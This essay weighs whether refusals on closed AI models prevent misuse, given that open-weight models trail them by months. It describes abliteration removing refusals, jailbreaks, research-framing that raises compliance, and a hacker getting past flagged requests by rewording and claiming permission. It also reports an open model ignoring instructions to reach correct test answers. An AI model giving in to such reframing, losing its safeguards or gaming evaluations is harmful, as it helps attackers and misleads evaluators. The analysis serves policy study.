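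Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures general ability with an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out a simple way to turn scores like these into months:

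lag = D − T

D is the release date of the open model, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so the lag by this method was at least five months. A lag calculated from a single model is rough, because Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

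Epoch gives open models' lag behind closed ones as four months, but it compares the 8-point gap between them to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two figures can differ because the lag is the time since closed models were as good as the open model is now, while the gap is the difference in points between the open model and the best closed model available now. If closed models have just improved sharply, open ones may need more than four months to catch up.

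Closed models became much better at hacking in the spring of 2026. By the time GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, both far more capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5.

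AISI would not predict whether open models would match April's improvements. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which matched them on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, because it wants governments to test such models. But CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on its own cyber tests.

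Other tests suggest a longer lag for the same model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on an index of cyber tests. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, released eight months earlier.

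None of these estimates covers fraud, and AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. The lag can differ a lot between tasks. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can interpret photographs of half-built furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

You also can't convert a lag in months directly into *h*. Suppose an open model is four months behind closed models. If the closed models of four months ago could do what the offender wants, he loses nothing by moving, and *h* is 1. If only the newest closed models can do it, *h* is 0 until the open model catches up.

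### What removing the refusals costs

An offender may also need a version of the open model that doesn't refuse, and making one could damage the model. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested this in six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers suppressed the part of each model responsible for refusals, then compared its score on 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with the original model's score. Four models scored slightly higher and two scored lower. The largest change was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%.

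Anthropic got a similar result with GLM-5.3, a much more capable model. Kumari reports that abliteration cut the share of harmful requests it refused from more than 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three tests, and left its general scientific ability much the same. Several other developers released altered versions within days of the model's launch.

Knowledge tests may miss some of what a user loses by moving. A drop from 75 correct answers to 73 is small, but a slightly higher error rate could ruin an attack on a network, which can take hundreds of actions. A fraudster who wants an email written would not notice the difference.

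Jailbreaking a mainstream model can also reduce its ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this with 28 jailbreaks, five Claude models and five sets of harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost almost nothing. Losses were still larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning and in an early test of tasks the model had to carry out by itself. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not have got past Anthropic's current filters. For long and difficult work such as hacking, an uncensored open model might therefore be about as useful as a better model with a jailbreak, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

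### When mainstream models already answer

A user has little reason to move if a mainstream model already gives him what he wants. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, tested how often this happens in a pilot benchmark published in July 2026. The benchmark covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had catalogued. Each test was a single text request, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers wrote three versions of each request, one with a harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose, and one that claimed to be for research.

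Graders checked nearly 2,500 answers for "uplift", meaning help beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar length of time. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful uplift, even though nearly all the models had safeguards. The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous.

Compliance depended heavily on the stated purpose and the subject. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but answered about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or using AI agents to plan and act.

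Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds, because a real user would keep trying. That is reasonable, but the 27 models tested included two abliterated ones as a worst case, which pushes the figure up. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model gave the same number of answers, and all the compliant answers from these two gave uplift, then a little over a quarter of the other 25 models' answers gave uplift. The figure also mostly describes open models, so it isn't a good estimate of how often ChatGPT or Claude would help. And uplift in a written answer does not show that anyone could carry out an attack with it.

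Open models were not always less cautious than closed ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot, and the Chinese model MiniMax came close behind. Tech Against Terrorism worries about open models because anyone can probably remove their safeguards and nobody can recall a model after its release. It wants developers to test whether they can strip the safeguards from their own models before publishing them, and to consider a controlled release, or none, if a highly capable model fails the test.

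The pilot suggests that many refused users would do better to reword a request than to change models. Claiming to be a researcher takes a few seconds and requires no new software. Users who are still refused after trying this gain more by moving, since the abliterated models answered nearly everything, but they have to accept any other ways in which the new model is worse.

### Hardware, rent and lost tools

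The open models that trail the closed ones by only a few months are much too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A copy compressed to half a byte per parameter still takes up 160 gigabytes, while a mid-range graphics card has perhaps 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression. The popular uncensored models with 8 billion parameters fit easily, but they are far weaker.

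A user who runs models only on his own computer could be close to a year behind the best models, while someone with access to large servers is only four to seven months behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier.

Renting solves the hardware problem and can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The cheapest run also achieved the least, so these costs are not directly comparable. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both models always solved. An offender who pays for his own usage may therefore save money by moving.

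But if a user rents access to a model, the company running it may be able to read his requests and can close his account. He could instead rent a bare server and install the model himself. This gives him more privacy but requires more skill, and the hosting company still has his payment details. Offenders therefore get all the privacy that attracts them to open models only if they accept a weaker model or can afford expensive machines.

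A user who moves also loses the tools built around mainstream products. Commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex let a model edit files, run programs, and continue a long job without constant instructions. A downloaded model comes without these tools. Free programs can do similar work, but the user has to choose one, connect it to the model, and fix whatever breaks. Someone who only wants a phishing email doesn't need any of these tools.

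Criminals face similar difficulties when they lose other software. In November 2025, police shut down Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that newer alternatives were available, but that the security firm Proofpoint noted customers still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods around them. This work falls mostly on people with an established way of working. Someone who has just tried a chatbot for the first time has nothing to rebuild, but also has less reason to make the effort to move.

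Reliability is harder to assess. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. A model that ignores instructions might cause trouble for an attacker, for example by setting off alarms he had told it to avoid. However, Irregular did not report that closed models follow such instructions better, so users may not lose any reliability by moving.

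### Lasting prevention and delay

A safeguard prevents the harm that some users would have done, because they never move. Others move but have to wait until an open model can do what they want, so the safeguard only delays them.

In a hypothetical example, a new closed model can do a harmful task that no earlier model could. Without safeguards, 100 people would misuse it, each doing one unit of harm a month, for a total of 2,400 units over two years. The company's safeguards block all of them. Sixty never move to another model, and the other 40 wait for an open model that can do the task, then each do one unit of harm a month with it.

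The 60 who never move account for 60 × 24 = 1,440 units of lasting prevention, however good the open models become. Delaying the other 40 prevents 40 more units for each month of lag. The last column shows the total if each of the 40 does five times as much harm as each of the 60.

| Lag | Lasting prevention | Prevented by delay | Total prevented | Total if those who move do five times the harm |
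|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,440 | 480 | 1,920 (80%) | 62% |
| 4 months | 1,440 | 160 | 1,600 (67%) | 36% |
| None | 1,440 | 0 | 1,440 (60%) | 23% |

When the lag falls from twelve months to four, the benefit of the delay falls by two-thirds, but total prevention only falls from 80% to 67%, because most of it came from people who never move. If the people who move do most of the harm, the same change cuts prevention from 62% to 36%. In general, the share of harm prevented is

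1 − m(1 − L/T),

where m is the share of the harm that would have come from people who move, L is the lag, and T is the period considered, which must be at least as long as the lag.

Lags of four and twelve months are both realistic. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. Today, someone who will only use his own computer also waits roughly twelve months for an open model to catch up, while a group that can rent large servers waits closer to four.

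The bottom row applies to tasks that old models already do well, such as writing phishing emails. In the Malla study, criminal services running on OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 already produced mostly readable emails. A fraudster whom a mainstream chatbot refuses in 2026 can therefore move without delay. The safeguard can still stop people who won't bother to move, but probably fewer than 60 in 100, because a small model on an ordinary laptop is enough. If only 30 in 100 gave up and everyone were equally harmful, the safeguard would prevent 30% of the harm.

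The example leaves out the harm people would probably do with a weaker tool while they wait. If they did half as much harm with it, the four-month delay would prevent 80 units instead of 160. The example also covers only one new ability. If closed models keep gaining dangerous abilities first, safeguards would delay the misuse of each one, so the benefit wouldn't end after four months.

For hacking, the delay may prevent more harm than the table shows, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. With a four-month lag, the 40 people who move do 800 units of harm in the remaining 20 months. If software companies used the four months to fix half of the flaws these people would have exploited, and the harm fell by half, that would prevent another 400 units, more than twice as much as the delay itself. Fraud offers less of this benefit, because it relies more on deceiving people, such as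 convincing an accountant that an email came from his boss, than on software flaws that can be patched.

### Do open models make restrictions pointless?

In a June 2026 Lawfare article, Uren argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He writes that ordinary hacking no longer requires the newest models, and he expects everyone will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's best on a desktop computer. He thinks governments should focus on improving security.

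Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained the files he had left on a hacked computer. He had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often with vague instructions, and the models supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack. Uren believes the man could now easily do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model running on his own machine.

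The case is better evidence that the safeguards were weak than that open models have made them irrelevant. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two closed models flagged only ten requests. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and stressed that he had permission to test the company's systems. He was never effectively refused, so he had no reason to move. Nobody has repeated his attacks with Qwen 3.6. Uren also says elsewhere in the article that open models speed up hacking for experts, and this man was not an expert.

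Restrictions would be pointless only if almost all the harm came from people who move and the delay prevented almost none of it. The estimates for hacking don't fit the second condition, since under the formula a four-month lag prevents 17% of the harm over two years even if everyone moves. Uren's argument is much stronger for phishing, where the lag is zero and restrictions prevent harm only when people give up. It may also hold for simple hacking that last year's models could do, although those figures are less certain.

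According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an analyst at GuidePoint Security saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, a new open model. Like other forum talk, this is evidence that offenders are interested in the model, but not that they use it or have moved to it from other models.

People who defend restrictions have to assume that many would-be offenders never move, or that defenders make good use of the delay. The first assumption has some support. Criminal chatbot services seem to have few paying customers, and the hackers in the logs that Cisco Talos collected mostly kept to closed models. But some of those hackers may have stayed because the closed models were still helping them, as they were the man in Addis Ababa. If safeguards were strict enough to stop such people, more of them would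 move, so the share who stay today can't be used as an estimate of the share who would give up. And even if most misusers never moved, the minority who did could do most of the harm.

There is better evidence that defenders can use the delay. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview and in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Kumari reports that trusted organisations using the model found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, though finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that even Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safety.

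Patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old software with the new reveals the flaw. Until users install an update, a published fix may put them in more danger than an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

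Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated and says the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. A four-month delay won't protect a hospital that takes six months to install updates.
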